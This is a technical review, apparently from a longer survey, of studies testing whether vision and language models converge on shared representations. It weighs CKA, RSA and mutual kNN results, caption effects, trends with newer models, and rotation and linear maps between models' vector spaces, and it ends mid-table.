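The ImageNet validation set allows a more direct test because it contains 50 photographs for each of 1,000 classes. Koepke and colleagues had Gemini describe every photograph at several lengths, from one short sentence to more than 1,000 words. They compared DINOv2, given the photographs, with twelve language models, given the descriptions. The ceiling was the agreement between two vision models given the same photographs. They corrected all scores for chance.

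| What the score compares | Image-text agreement as a share of the vision ceiling |
| --- | --- |
| CKA, all items | 83–92% |
| RSA, all pairs of items | 51–58% |
| RSA, pairs within one class | 77–85% |
| RSA, averages of whole classes | about 84% (0.79 against 0.94) |

The ceiling depends on which vision models are used to measure it. Related versions of DINOv2 reach an RSA of about 0.95 with each other, while DINOv2 and DINOv3 reach about 0.82. In one image-text comparison, DINOv2 and OpenLLaMA scored 0.55, which is 58 percent of the 0.95 ceiling and 67 percent of the 0.82 ceiling.

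The claim that only coarse structure is shared rests mainly on the contrast between CKA and RSA. The few directions that dominate CKA tend to separate broad groups, while RSA weights every pair of items equally. Koepke and colleagues conclude that the gap is smallest for coarse structure and largest for fine structure.

The third row of the table makes this harder to accept. Among photographs from a single class, image and language models reach 77 to 85 percent of the ceiling, about the same share as for the averages of whole classes. The low figure of 51 to 58 percent comes from all pairs together. With 1,000 classes, fewer than one pair in a thousand lies within a class, so that figure mostly reflects comparisons between classes, such as whether a particular gull is closer to a particular boat than to a particular bus. The percentages have different denominators, so they aren't strictly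 comparable, but they don't support the idea that the models agree only on categories.

Koepke and colleagues looked for where the agreement lies by reducing each model's vectors to the few directions with the most variation, recomputing the distances, and then adding directions back. For DINOv2 and OpenLLaMA, RSA peaked at 0.75 with only three directions and fell to 0.55 with all of them. CKA fell by only 0.01 over the same range. The three directions make up 80 percent of the weight in CKA but contain about 30 percent of each model's variation. For pairs of vision models and pairs of language models, neither score fell by more than 0.02. RSA peaked at three directions in 23 of 24 tests with twelve language models.

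With the photographs in each class averaged first, RSA between images and text fell by only 0.05 to 0.08 after its peak. Differences among photographs of the same class therefore cause most of the drop seen without averaging.

Image and language models share more than three directions. Herbst and colleagues ran a similar compression, measuring alignment with mutual kNN, and found that about 100 of the language models' 1,536 to 5,120 dimensions preserve the alignment, but that it collapses under stronger compression. They used Wikipedia pictures and other captioned photographs rather than ImageNet, which may explain part of the difference. The measures also differ. Three directions are enough to put many pairs of distances in roughly the right order, but finding an item's nearest neighbors takes more detail, some of which both kinds of model evidently share.

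### Missing information or different organization

A gap between image and text models could have two causes. The caption may omit things that the photograph shows, or both models may have the same information but organize it differently. The second would be a more serious problem for the Platonic hypothesis, because Huh and colleagues already accept that missing information limits alignment.

Koepke and colleagues argue that the gap between vision and language models comes from how the models organize information. If it came from missing detail in the captions, longer captions should close it. On the 1,024 Wikipedia pictures, longer Gemini captions raised RSA between images and text from 0.48 to 0.64 and CKA from 0.66 to 0.82. But the gains stopped well below the ceiling, at around 250 words on these pictures and 100 to 250 words on ImageNet. Language models agreed closely with one another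 at every caption length. Six of them ordered the items within ImageNet classes almost identically, with correlations of 0.94 to 0.98, so the fine structure in the text vectors is not random noise.

The original Wikipedia captions do seem to have lowered the scores. Even two language models from different families scored only 0.75 against each other on those captions, compared with 0.92 or more on Gemini's. When Herbst and colleagues shortened detailed human-written captions, alignment also fell, though the ranking of the model pairs stayed largely the same.

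The plateau is reasonable evidence that vision and language models organize information differently, but it isn't conclusive. A caption may still be incomplete when the score stops improving after 250 words. The extra words may repeat earlier details, and some features of a photograph, such as the exact pose of a bird, are hard to describe at any length. The tests also average a language model's vectors over the whole caption, so a detail mentioned once in 500 words has little effect on the score.

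The ceiling is also a problem because it is set by models that receive identical input. Two language models that agree at 0.95 have read the same caption, with the same omissions and phrasing, and two vision models have received the same lighting and camera angle. An image model and a language model share none of these details, so they would fall short of that ceiling even if they organized the world identically. Koepke and colleagues find structure in the lesser directions that each modality orders consistently and the other never matches, but one would also expect this if photographs contain viewpoint and captions contain style. A fairer ceiling would come from comparing two language models that read different people's descriptions of the same photograph.

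Results from He and colleagues suggest that wording affects alignment. They averaged a language model's vectors over several captions of the same picture, and alignment rose until about ten captions. People wrote only five captions for each picture, and Gemini rephrased those to make the rest without being given the picture, so the added captions can't have contained anything new about it. The gain from them must have come from averaging out the phrasing, which means that part of the mismatch reflected neither missing facts about the scene nor a different way of organizing it.

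Models trained jointly on images and text provide another check. They place pictures and captions in one shared space, so the organization of the two should match as well as training can make it. In the tests by Herbst and colleagues, CLIP reached a mutual kNN score of only 0.32 between photographs and captions on COCO, a set of everyday scenes with short human captions, and 0.29 on DOCCI, which has long, detailed ones. Separately trained image and language models did slightly better, at above 0.3. The strongest joint model, Qwen3-VL-Embedding, reached 0.41 and 0.45, below the roughly 0.5 or more that pairs of models from the same modality reach. Since even models trained to align the two modalities fall short of the same-modality level, part of the gap probably comes from the difference between a photograph and its caption. These scores are for ten neighbors among 1,024 items, so they don't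 measure agreement in finer neighborhoods.

Where vision and language models organize items differently, the cause may be how language models are trained rather than their use of text. Results from Balestriero and LeCun are consistent with this. Their small text encoder, trained on paired texts instead of next-token prediction, aligned with DINOv2 better than a far larger language model did. It is unknown whether such training would also improve agreement among a million items, because they tested it at one percent of that scale.

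Koepke and colleagues propose separating the two causes by testing whether a system can turn an image into text and then reconstruct the image from the text alone. If a description of under a thousand words were enough for an accurate reconstruction, missing information could not explain the remaining gap. They leave this experiment to future work.

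## Do stronger language models still align more with vision models?

The Platonic hypothesis predicts that the gap between image and text models will shrink as the models improve. Huh and colleagues based this on language models available by early 2024, and two later studies repeated the test with newer ones. Koepke and colleagues find that alignment levels off, while Herbst and colleagues find that it still rises as language models become more capable, provided the captions describe the pictures well. The trends that Gröger and colleagues and You and colleagues report can't resolve this disagreement, because both groups used the same twelve language models from older families (BLOOMZ, OpenLLaMA and LLaMA).

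### The old trend line and 36 newer models

Koepke and colleagues kept the original 1,024 captioned Wikipedia pictures and the original score, mutual kNN with $k = 10$. They compared four sizes of DINOv2 with 55 language models, 19 from the 2024 study and 36 newer ones, including versions of Qwen3, Gemma 3, OLMo 3 and OpenAI's GPT-OSS.

They measured ability with six tests. Wikitext (predicting text), HellaSwag and GSM8K match or closely resemble the measures in the 2024 study. They added the ARC Challenge (school science questions), MMLU (general knowledge) and LogiQA2 (logical reasoning). For each test, they fitted a straight line to the 19 old models that predicts alignment from the test score. They then used the line to predict the alignment of the newer models and computed

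$$R^2 = 1 - \frac{\sum_i (a_i - \hat a_i)^2}{\sum_i (a_i - \bar a)^2}$$

Here $a_i$ is a newer model's measured alignment, $\hat a_i$ is the line's prediction, and $\bar a$ is the average alignment of the newer models. A value of 1 means perfect prediction, and 0 means the line does no better than predicting the average for every model. A negative value means it does worse, which can happen on new data but not on the data used to fit the line.

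The table shows results averaged over the four sizes of DINOv2. For RSA and CKA, Koepke and colleagues corrected the scores for chance and fitted separate lines.

| Test | Old models, mutual kNN | Newer models, mutual kNN | Newer models, RSA | Newer models, CKA |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Wikitext | 0.73 | 0.49 | −0.07 | −0.31 |
| HellaSwag | 0.75 | 0.30 | −0.26 | −0.42 |
| ARC Challenge | 0.70 | −0.58 | −0.63 | −0.75 |
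| MMLU | 0.43 | −0.66 | −0.62 | −0.49 |
| LogiQA2 | 0.43 | −1.41 | −1.11 | −1.28 |
| GSM8K | 0.34 | −1.75 | −1.43 | −1.22 |

With mutual kNN, the trend among the old models partly continues on Wikitext and HellaSwag but fails on the other four tests. The failure is clearest on the ARC Challenge, because the line fitted the old models well there. On MMLU, LogiQA2 and GSM8K, the line explained less than half of the variation even among the old models, so there was less of a trend to continue. The same is true with CKA, where $R^2$ among the old models was at most 0.32.

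A newer model has the same alignment score whichever test measures its ability, so the six mutual kNN values differ only because the tests place the models at different points along the line. Koepke and colleagues note that HellaSwag and Wikitext are increasingly saturated, meaning that recent models have little room left to improve on them. If so, the newer models do only slightly better than the best older ones, and the line barely has to extend past them. The partial success on these two tests is therefore weak evidence that the trend continues.

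### What a negative value does not show

A negative $R^2$ means that the old line predicts badly, but alignment could still be rising with ability. In the invented example below, the first row gives the line's predictions for four new models, ordered from weakest to strongest, and the other rows give two possible sets of measurements.

| | Weakest | | | Strongest | $R^2$ | Correlation with the predictions |
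| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Old line's prediction | 0.14 | 0.15 | 0.16 | 0.17 | | |
| No trend | 0.13 | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.13 | −3.5 | 0 |
| Same slope, lower level | 0.12 | 0.13 | 0.14 | 0.15 | −2.2 | 1 |

In the last row, alignment rises with ability at the same rate as before, but every model is 0.02 below the line, and $R^2$ is still negative.

The plots by Koepke and colleagues seem closer to the "no trend" row. Newer models that beat Llama-3-70B, the strongest older model, on the reasoning and knowledge tests don't have higher mutual kNN scores. For RSA and CKA, Koepke and colleagues also fitted smooth curves, which don't assume a straight line, to all 55 models. On every test, the curves flatten over the range of the newer models.

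Koepke and colleagues also tested whether post-training could be responsible. Many recent models are trained further after they learn to predict text, for example to follow instructions or to imitate another model's reasoning, and this might move their representations away from those of vision models. The study compared 25 recent models without post-training and 20 with it. $R^2$ was negative for both groups on all six tests, so post-training can't be the whole explanation.

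This includes HellaSwag and Wikitext, where the values for the mixed set of 36 were positive. One possible reason is that some of the variation in the mixed set came from the difference between the two groups. Within a single group there is less variation to explain, so errors of the same size produce a lower $R^2$.

The vision models could also limit alignment. All four sizes of DINOv2 gave the same result, but they belong to one model family. Koepke and colleagues leave the case where vision and language models improve together to future work.

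### Better captions

Herbst and colleagues suspected that the earlier result depended on the Wikipedia captions. They used the same alignment score to compare 21 language models, from the BLOOMZ, Llama, Mistral, Qwen, Gemma and DeepSeek families, with DINOv3 on several sets of captioned pictures. They then computed the correlation between the models' alignment and their MMLU results.

| Pictures and captions | Correlation with MMLU | p-value |
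| --- | --- | --- |
| WIT: short, noisy captions from Wikipedia | 0.46 | 0.03 |
| CC3M: short, machine-written captions | 0.26 | 0.25 |
| DOCCI: long, detailed captions written by people | 0.66 | 0.001 |
| DOCCI, captions cut to about a tenth | 0.59 | 0.005 |

On DOCCI, alignment also correlated with ARC Challenge scores at 0.73. Correcting for chance did not change either DOCCI result. The correlation with GSM8K was not significant. Herbst and colleagues suggest that MMLU and ARC depend on knowledge of the world, which pictures also contain, while arithmetic has less to do with anything visible.

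Koepke and colleagues' results fit this explanation fairly well. The old line fails on four tests, least on ARC and MMLU and most on LogiQA2 and GSM8K.

The shortened captions are meant to show that length alone doesn't matter. Qwen3-8B, a language model, summarized the human descriptions, keeping the most important content. In Herbst and colleagues' example, a description of a toy bear shrinks from roughly 180 words to 35. The short version still mentions the bear, its hat and bow, the dresser, a paddle and a cube game, whereas a Wikipedia caption may give only the name of a town.

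The weakest correlation, on CC3M, is harder to explain. Herbst and colleagues call the CC3M captions noisy, but the captions are machine-written descriptions of the pictures, like the shortened DOCCI captions. The two datasets also contain different pictures, so comparing them can't show that the captions caused the weaker correlation.

### Why the two studies disagree

On the Wikipedia data, the studies disagree less than their conclusions suggest. Herbst and colleagues describe their own correlations on WIT and CC3M as weak to moderate and consistent with the earlier check. The designs differ in several ways:

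| | 55-model check | 21-model study |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Captions | Wikipedia | Wikipedia, CC3M, DOCCI, shortened DOCCI |
| Vision model | DINOv2, four sizes | DINOv3, one size |
| Statistic | how well the old models' line predicts newer models | correlation |
| Models in the statistic | newer ones only | all 21, old and new together |
| Tests of ability | six | three |

The choice of statistic could account for much of the disagreement. A correlation across old and new models can be high even if alignment has stopped rising. For example, if six models, ordered by ability, have alignments of 0.10, 0.12, 0.14, 0.14, 0.14 and 0.14, the correlation between alignment and rank is 0.83, although the best four models have the same alignment. Herbst and colleagues included BLOOMZ and the original LLaMA, which are much weaker than the newest models in their set. Their result shows that more knowledgeable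 models tend to be better aligned on good captions, but not that alignment is still rising among the best ones.

The captions probably matter too. Even two language models from different families agree less on the original Wikipedia captions than on detailed ones, so a better language model's advantage is less likely to show up there. Koepke and colleagues found that alignment between language models and a model of sound didn't rise with language ability, and they similarly suggest that the audio captions may have been too short.

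With only 21 models, however, the correlations are imprecise. By a standard approximation (not a calculation from the paper), the 95 percent interval is about 0.04 to 0.74 for the WIT correlation and about 0.32 to 0.85 for DOCCI. These intervals overlap widely. Because both correlations use the same models, a direct test of the difference would be more precise, but Herbst and colleagues don't report one.

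The change of vision model explains less. With DINOv3, the trend on WIT was still only moderate. DINOv3 and Qwen3-8B, both from 2025, reached an alignment score of 0.143 on the 1,024 Wikipedia pictures, while DINOv2 and OpenLLaMA, both from 2023, reached 0.135 in the tests by Koepke and colleagues. This compares only one pair of models from each period, but two years of progress in vision and language models seem to have added little alignment on this dataset.

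A decisive test would change only the captions. Koepke and colleagues already have detailed Gemini captions for the 1,024 Wikipedia pictures, though they used them with only twelve language models and for a different purpose. The test would run the 36 newer models on both sets of captions, with DINOv2 and DINOv3, and measure how alignment changes with MMLU score among those models alone. If alignment rises with MMLU score on the Gemini captions but not on the originals, the plateau comes from the data. If it stays flat on both, the trend has ended, at least for these models. The method needs the output of every layer, so both studies used only models with openly available weights, and neither covers the leading commercial systems.

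Until someone runs this test, the evidence supports only the claim that knowledgeable language models align better with vision models than weak ones do. The steady rise that Huh and colleagues found has not continued in newer models on the same data.

### Where in the networks the agreement appears

Herbst and colleagues scored every pair of layers on the Wikipedia data. The image and language models agreed mainly in their later layers, with a peak score of 0.143 between layer 21 of DINOv3 and layer 30 of Qwen3-8B. The final layers never gave the highest score and were sometimes far below it, probably because they are specialized for the training task, such as choosing the next token.

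Models of the same modality align over a wider range of layers. Two vision models had three broad blocks of matching layers with scores above 0.3 and reached 0.538 in the later ones. Qwen3-8B and NV-Embed-v2, a model that turns texts into vectors for search, scored around 0.5 across many early and middle layers.

Herbst and colleagues compressed the vectors by keeping only the directions along which they vary most. On the Wikipedia data, keeping enough directions to account for 40 percent of the variation preserved the alignment for most models and sometimes slightly improved it. On DOCCI they had to keep more, perhaps because detailed captions make finer distinctions between pictures.

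The roughly 100 directions that were enough for the language models on the Wikipedia data were also enough on DOCCI. Much of what a language model represents about a caption therefore does not contribute to its agreement with a vision model, and some of it reduces that agreement.

### Comparing the scores with jointly trained models

Herbst and colleagues also asked how high a cross-modal score of 0.3 really is. For comparison, they used randomly initialized networks, pairs of models from the same modality, and three systems that learned from images and text together: CLIP, SigLIP 2 (a similar system from Google) and the newer Qwen3-VL-Embedding-8B. The jointly trained systems scored as follows:

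| | WIT | COCO | DOCCI |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CLIP | 0.199 | 0.317 | 0.292 |
| SigLIP 2 | 0.079 | 0.285 | 0.258 |
| Qwen3-VL-Embedding-8B | 0.218 | 0.407 | 0.445 |

The separately trained pairs scored above 0.3 on COCO and DOCCI. They beat CLIP and SigLIP 2, but not Qwen3-VL-Embedding-8B or pairs of models from the same modality.

The text models in this comparison, NV-Embed-v2 and Qwen3-Embedding-8B, are built to give similar texts similar vectors. Ordinary language models are not, so the result doesn't mean that any good language model beats CLIP. On the Wikipedia data, DINOv3 paired with the ordinary Qwen3-8B reached 0.143, below CLIP's 0.199.

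Models that were never trained together can score higher on mutual kNN than CLIP's image and text encoders do. This is because CLIP's training compares images with captions, while mutual kNN compares neighbor lists computed within each modality, and CLIP's training doesn't directly require those lists to match.

An invented example with four items shows how far apart the two can be. Suppose a jointly trained model places every picture and caption on a circle, at these angles:

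| Item | Picture | Caption |
| --- | --- | --- |
| duck on a lake | 10° | 350° |
| boat on a lake | 80° | 100° |
| bus in a street | 190° | 170° |
| pigeon in a street | 260° | 280° |

Each picture is 20 degrees from its own caption and at least 90 degrees from any other caption, so the model matches pictures to captions perfectly. Among the pictures, however, the duck's nearest neighbor is the boat, because both are on a lake. Among the captions, it is the pigeon, because both are birds. The other three items also have different nearest neighbors in the two lists, so mutual kNN with $k = 1$ is 0.

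If every picture had the same vector as its caption, the neighbor lists would match too. CLIP's picture and caption vectors aren't that close, so its score also depends on how well its image and text networks each compare items within their own modality. CLIP's text network is much smaller than an 8-billion-parameter embedding model, which may put it at a disadvantage. CLIP and SigLIP 2 also accept only 77 and 64 tokens of text, respectively, so Herbst and colleagues had to split longer captions into pieces and average the results. That could lower the scores on DOCCI but hardly on COCO, where captions are short.

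The choice of layers doesn't explain the result. Herbst and colleagues used the best pair of layers for separately trained models but the final shared layer for the joint models. When they used the best pair for the joint models too, no score rose by more than 0.016.

A high mutual kNN score is thus neither necessary nor sufficient for matching pictures to captions. A model can do well on both, as Qwen3-VL-Embedding-8B does: its developers report that it is among the best at such matching, and it also has the highest cross-modal score. But DINOv3 and a text-embedding model can share three of ten neighbors and still have vectors with different numbers of dimensions, which can't be compared directly. Finding the caption for a picture with two separately trained models therefore requires a map from one model's vectors to the other's. Shi and colleagues rank the ways of comparing representations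 from weak to strict, with neighbor overlap near the bottom and the full Platonic claim at the top.

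## Can one model's representations be mapped onto another's?

Researchers fit a map from one model's vectors for pictures to another model's vectors for their captions, using some picture-caption pairs, and then check whether it works on others.

Testing the map on new items matters because a flexible map can memorize the pairs it was fitted on. If an image model gives each picture 768 numbers, a linear map can send up to 768 linearly independent picture vectors to any targets. A linear map fitted on 100 pictures and their captions will therefore usually fit those 100 perfectly, even if the captions were shuffled first.

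The more freedom a map has, the weaker its success is as evidence that the models were alike to begin with. A rotation can't change lengths or angles, so it works on new items only if both models arrange them in the same shape. A linear map can also stretch and shear the space, and a neural network can bend it.

Early tests used linear maps or known pairs. *Linearly Mapping from Image to Text Space* (Merullo, Castricato and colleagues, 2022) trained a linear layer to pass the output of an image encoder with fixed weights into a language model. *Do Vision and Language Encoders Represent the World Similarly?* (Maniparambil, Akshulakov and colleagues, 2024) matched images to captions across encoders that had not been trained together, by searching for pairings with a high CKA.

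*Towards a Learning Theory of Representation Alignment* (2025) relates maps to similarity scores. It gives an upper bound, based on kernel alignment, on the error after joining parts of two models. The bound holds even if the models handle different modalities.

### Matching without known pairs

If two models place the same things at the same relative distances, it should be possible to match pictures to words without any known pairs. Suppose an image model has three unlabeled groups of pictures, X, Y and Z. The similarities are 0.75 for X and Y, 0.25 for X and Z, and 0.12 for Y and Z. A language model gives 0.80 for dog and cat, 0.20 for dog and airplane, and 0.10 for cat and airplane. There are six ways to assign the words to the groups, and we can measure how well each one fits by adding up the squared differences between the two sets of similarities.

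The assignment X = dog, Y = cat, Z = airplane gives 0.005. Swapping dog and cat gives 0.031, and every assignment that misplaces the airplane gives more than 0.6. The airplane is therefore easy to identify, but distinguishing the dog from the cat depends on small differences that a little noise could reverse.

In *It's a (Blind) Match! Towards Vision-Language Correspondence without Parallel Data*, Schnaus, Araslanov and Cremers (2025) tried to match images to text without paired examples, using 33 vision models, 27 language models and four datasets. They averaged the vectors of all the pictures in each class, did the same for its text descriptions, and searched for the best assignment of picture classes to text classes. With $N$ classes there are $N!$ possible assignments, and even a leading commercial solver fails on some problems with fewer than 30 classes, so they built a faster approximate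 solver.

They found nontrivial matches for many sets of classes and built a classifier that sorts pictures into named categories without using any image-text pairs. But accuracy depended heavily on which classes they chose, and part of their method is finding sets where a match is likely. Averaging over a class also removes the differences among its pictures, so the result applies only to relations between categories.

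In *Harnessing the Universal Geometry of Embeddings*, Jha, Zhang and colleagues (2025) translated between text-embedding models, again without pairs. Their system, vec2vec, learns to map each model's vectors into a shared space and back out. During training, a second network learns to distinguish translated vectors from real ones, while the translator is trained to make them indistinguishable. The objective also encourages translation to preserve distances between vectors, and to recover the original vector when a translation is reversed.

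For each pair of models, the researchers used a million passages per model, with no overlap between the two sets. They then translated new vectors and looked for the nearest one among 8,192 candidates. The nearest candidate was correct 82 to 100 percent of the time, depending on the models. In 6 of the 20 directions, all between three models built on the same base network, BERT, it was correct at least 99 percent of the time even without translation. In the other 14, it was almost never correct without translation.

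Jha and colleagues trained the translator on search questions and Wikipedia answers. It often did much worse on medical records, with an accuracy of only 1 percent in one direction. Training was also unstable, so they kept the best of several runs. Their stronger version of the Platonic hypothesis covers only models with the same modality and objective, so these results support convergence among text models but do not settle whether image and text models converge.

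### Training an adapter for fine detail

Yoon, Yue and Kim (2025), in *Escaping Plato's Cave*, asked whether training could bring out finer agreement. Their method, JAM (Joint Autoencoder Modulator), leaves an image model and a language model unchanged and trains a small network on top of each. Each network compresses its model's vector to 256 numbers and learns to reconstruct the original from them. A second objective moves the compressed vectors of a picture and its caption closer together.

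They tested JAM on SugarCrepe, a benchmark that gives each photograph a true caption and an altered version that replaces a detail, adds one, or swaps two. CKA and three other similarity measures gave almost the same scores for true and altered captions. The table shows how often each method picked the true caption when applied to Gemma 2 (2 billion parameters) and DINOv2. Guessing would give 50 percent.

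| Method | Replace | Add | Swap |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| JAM, trained on true captions only | 65% | 58% | 57% |
| Linear map, trained against altered captions | 86% | 92% | 63% |
| JAM, trained against altered captions | 88% | 96% | 80% |
| CLIP, as released | 81% | 78% | 65% |

JAM beat CLIP after training on only 200 to 1,000 pairs. Nearly all of its advantage came from training on altered captions from the same benchmark, so it may partly have learned to recognize altered captions regardless of the picture. That training doesn't fully explain the advantage, though, because CLIP scored only 75, 93 and 67 percent after further training on the same data. A control that trains JAM with the wrong pictures would show how much of its advantage comes from the captions alone.

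Yoon and colleagues report no consistent gain from larger models. But in their results, the Swap score rose by 3 to 7 points in all three language-model families when they enlarged both the language model and DINOv2. With so little training data, neither conclusion is reliable.

### What the Jacobian lens computes

Murphy and Brostow (November 2026) make the strongest claim for a simple map in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis in Jacobian-Space*. They compare how changes inside a model affect its output, whereas most earlier work compares how models represent inputs.

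A language model scores each word in its vocabulary by taking the inner product of its final vector with a fixed "readout" vector for that word. The Jacobian lens, which Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues introduced earlier in 2026 for Anthropic's Claude models, finds the direction at an earlier layer in which a small push raises a given word's score the most:

1. Run the model on ordinary text and calculate how a tiny change in each number at layer $\ell$ would change each number in the final vector, at the same position and later ones. The table of these rates is the Jacobian.
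2. Average the table over many positions and texts to get $J_\ell$.
3. Carry the readout vector $u_t$ of each word $t$ back through the average table:

$$v_t = J_\ell^\top u_t$$

For example, suppose each vector has two numbers, the rows of $J_\ell$ are (1, 0.5) and (0, 2), and the readout vector for "elephant" is (1, 1). Then $v_{\text{elephant}}$ is (1, 2.5). Adding (0, 0.1) to the vector at the earlier layer changes the final vector by (0.05, 0.2), which raises the score for "elephant" by 0.25. The inner product of (0, 0.1) with $v_{\text{elephant}}$ gives the same number directly.

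Murphy and Brostow call the collection of these vectors the model's J-space. They compared 23 language models from five families on 1,456 words and measured agreement with a version of CKA corrected for sample size. Agreement between families rose from 0.50 at the first layer to 0.78 in late layers, compared with 0.002 for shuffled words. The readout vectors alone, without the lens, scored 0.64.

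### Fitting a rotation on some words and testing it on others

Murphy and Brostow mapped word vectors from model A to model B by fitting the rotation that brings A's vectors as close as possible to B's for a set of shared words. In the earlier toy example, the rotation that fits the dog and the cat turns every vector by ninety degrees. If A represents a duck as (0.6, 0.8), the rotation predicts (−0.8, 0.6) for B without using B's vector for the duck.

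Between language models, they fitted each rotation on 6,000 words and tested it on 300 others that shared no stems with those 6,000. They added each test word's rotated vector to model B's hidden states as it processed text and measured how the probabilities of 2,499 other words changed. For example, pushing a model toward "dog" should also raise the probability of "puppy" more than that of "carburetor". They then repeated this with B's own vector for the word and correlated the two sets of changes.

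In the middle layers, the correlation was 0.78 for the rotation and 0.85 for the best linear map, fitted by ridge regression. The headline figure of 92 percent is the first number divided by the second, averaged over 56 pairings of models. It therefore compares side effects, not the strength of the push toward the target word. On that strength, the rotation did as well as the linear map in late layers.

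This result doesn't depend on the lens. In the same kind of test, a rotation of ordinary representations reached 0.81, compared with 0.89 for the best linear map. So for language models, a rotation captures most of what a linear map can transfer.

Murphy and Brostow partly explain why a rotation should be enough. Most of these networks rescale each vector to a standard length before passing it to the next layer. Murphy and Brostow prove that the internal space of such a network can be rotated, but not stretched, without changing what the network computes. The angles between its J-space vectors are therefore real properties of the network. But this result applies to each network separately and doesn't explain why two networks should have similar angles. To explain that, Murphy and Brostow rely on the Platonic hypothesis as a conjecture.

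### An elephant in a photograph of a dog

Murphy and Brostow then moved vectors from language models into Qwen3-VL, a vision-language model from Alibaba. They mapped the readout vectors for Qwen3-VL's answers back into its vision encoder, which gave each word a direction in the space of image-patch vectors. Using 1,446 words, they fitted a rotation from the word vectors of Llama-3.1-8B, a model trained only on text, to these directions. They subtracted Llama's vector for "dog" from its vector for "elephant" and rotated the difference. When they added the result to the patch vectors of a photograph of a dog, Qwen3-VL reported an elephant.

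Across 24 such swaps and four language models, Qwen3-VL named the new object 87 percent of the time, compared with 99 percent when the vector was its own. When the researchers put two dog photographs side by side and changed the patches of only one, it named the new object only for that half in 92 percent of tests. Its answers to questions about properties, such as whether the object has legs, matched the new object 74 percent of the time, compared with 6 percent when the patches were left unchanged.

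They ran similar tests on an image generator and on image classifiers. The table gives the average results.

| From, to | Fitted on | Tested on | Rotation | Best linear map | Receiver's own vector |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Language models to Qwen3-VL (names the new object) | 1,446 words | 12 classes | 87% | 84% | 99% |
| Language models to SDXL, an image generator (draws the new object) | 6,980 words | 40 classes | 55% | 66% | 89% |
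| Language models to image classifiers (rise in score, in nats) | 582–588 names | 120 classes | 3.10 | 3.68 | 13.5 |
| Image classifiers to language models (rise in score, in nats) | 582–588 names | 120 classes | 3.11 | 3.66 | 15.7 |

The Qwen3-VL comparison depends on the strength of the push, and each map has its own best strength in the table. At the linear map's best strength, the linear map leads by 85 to 72 percent.

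### How far the rotation reaches

The elephant result covers only 12 held-out classes, all everyday objects. In one version of the test, the average was 80 percent, with a 95 percent interval from 66 to 93. The push also has some effect regardless of the picture, since Qwen3-VL named the new object on about 26 percent of plain gray images.

Qwen3-VL is also a weak test of whether vision and language models converge when trained separately. It trained on text and on images paired with text, and the vectors in its vision encoder come from the words of its answers. The rotation therefore connects another language model's vocabulary to Qwen3-VL's, which training had already connected to images.

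The controls fit this interpretation. Rotating GloVe vectors, which are built only from word co-occurrence counts, succeeded 51 percent of the time. Linear maps between plain readout vectors reached 78 percent, only about six points below the lens. The ordinary patch vectors of Qwen3-VL's vision encoder, averaged over captioned images, shared no detectable geometry with the language models before any map was applied.

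The 19 image classifiers are a stricter test because they never trained on text. All are vision transformers that learned to sort ImageNet photographs into 1,000 numbered classes. The rotation worked in both directions for all 437 pairs of classifier and language model, but the rotated vector had only 20 to 23 percent of the effect of the receiving model's own vector. These percentages are on a logarithmic scale. In a classifier, the rotated vector's rise of 3.1 nats multiplies the odds of the target class relative to the others about twentyfold, while the classifier's own vector multiplies them several hundred thousandfold.

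About two-thirds of the rise also went to closely related classes. The target class rose more than all its relatives in 47 percent of tests, compared with 29 percent expected by chance. So the rotation pushes a classifier toward roughly the right kind of object but only sometimes toward the exact class, much as one would expect if the models share mainly coarse structure.

Even these classifiers had some human guidance, because ImageNet takes its hierarchy of classes from WordNet, a database of English words. A network that learned to separate those classes has learned distinctions that English speakers have named.

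The method fails on image models that learned without labels, which are the closest to the original hypothesis. Murphy and Brostow added a linear classifier to 14 versions of DINOv2 and DINOv3. The models' ordinary representations agreed with those of language models at a mutual kNN of 0.215, but their J-spaces agreed at only 0.140, below the 0.174 measured after replacing the trained layers with random ones. J-space agreement also fell as the models grew. Murphy and Brostow conclude that it seems to require a network trained all the way through to a meaningful output, such as words or named classes.

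V-JEPA 2, a video model trained without labels, is a partial exception. A rotation mapped vectors between it and video models trained on action labels. But Meta had trained V-JEPA 2's classifier on those same labels, and the test didn't include a language model.

### The argument that no linear map exists

A month earlier, Gideoni, Gelberg and colleagues (2026) had reached a nearly opposite conclusion in *Persistent Representational Misalignment Induces Vision-Language Model Failures*. They argue that no linear map can align existing vision and language representations, that this misalignment comes from the data, and that larger models won't remove it.

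Their argument starts with analogies. In a language model, the vector for "king" minus "man" is close to "queen" minus "woman". If a linear map carries every concept from one model to another, it must also carry every such relation. Write $v_i$ for the vectors of the concepts in the first model and $w_i$ for those in the second. Gideoni and colleagues prove that a linear map sending each $v_i$ to $w_i$ exists if and only if, for all weights $a_i$,

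$$\sum_i a_i v_i = 0 \quad\text{implies}\quad \sum_i a_i w_i = 0$$

They also prove that a distance-preserving map between the two models exists if and only if the inner products between concepts are all the same in both.

To test the first condition, Gideoni and colleagues collected 5 to 10 pictures for each of 746 concepts and checked 15,455 analogies. For "A is to B as C is to D", they computed B − A + C and looked for D among the ten concepts nearest the result. D was there more than 75 percent of the time for every text-embedding model, but less than 45 percent of the time for every vision model. They conclude that the two kinds of model contain different analogies, so no linear map between them can preserve all the concepts.

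This conclusion follows in only one direction. The condition concerns relations that hold in the first model and fail in the second. Since text has analogies that vision lacks, the result counts against a map from text to vision. A map from vision to text, which is the direction a VLM needs, can still exist. In the paper's own example, one model represents four concepts as 1, 2, 3 and 4, and the other as (1, 1), (2, 1), (3, 2) and (4, 2). No linear map takes the first model's representations to the second's, but dropping the second coordinate maps the second's back to the first's.

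The theorem also concerns exact relations, but real analogies hold only approximately. For many vision models, the 746 concept vectors have 768 coordinates and are probably linearly independent. If so, the proof guarantees that a map exists, though that map might merely memorize the concepts. The analogy test is also hard for vision models because the concepts include countries, currencies and words like "unreasonable", which are difficult to photograph.

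For the second condition, Gideoni and colleagues measured how much the cosine similarity of two pictures differs from that of their captions. In one case, two pictures of birds had a similarity of −0.06 and their captions 0.97. The table gives the typical gap for several pairs of models on COCO, as a multiple of the gap between two related text models.

| Models compared | Relative gap |
| --- | --- |
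| Two sizes of DINOv3 | 1.3 |
| DINOv3 and a text model | 3.3 |
| CLIP's image and text networks | 2.9 |
| DINOv3 and CLIP's image network | 10.9 |
| A text model and CLIP's text network | 11.2 |

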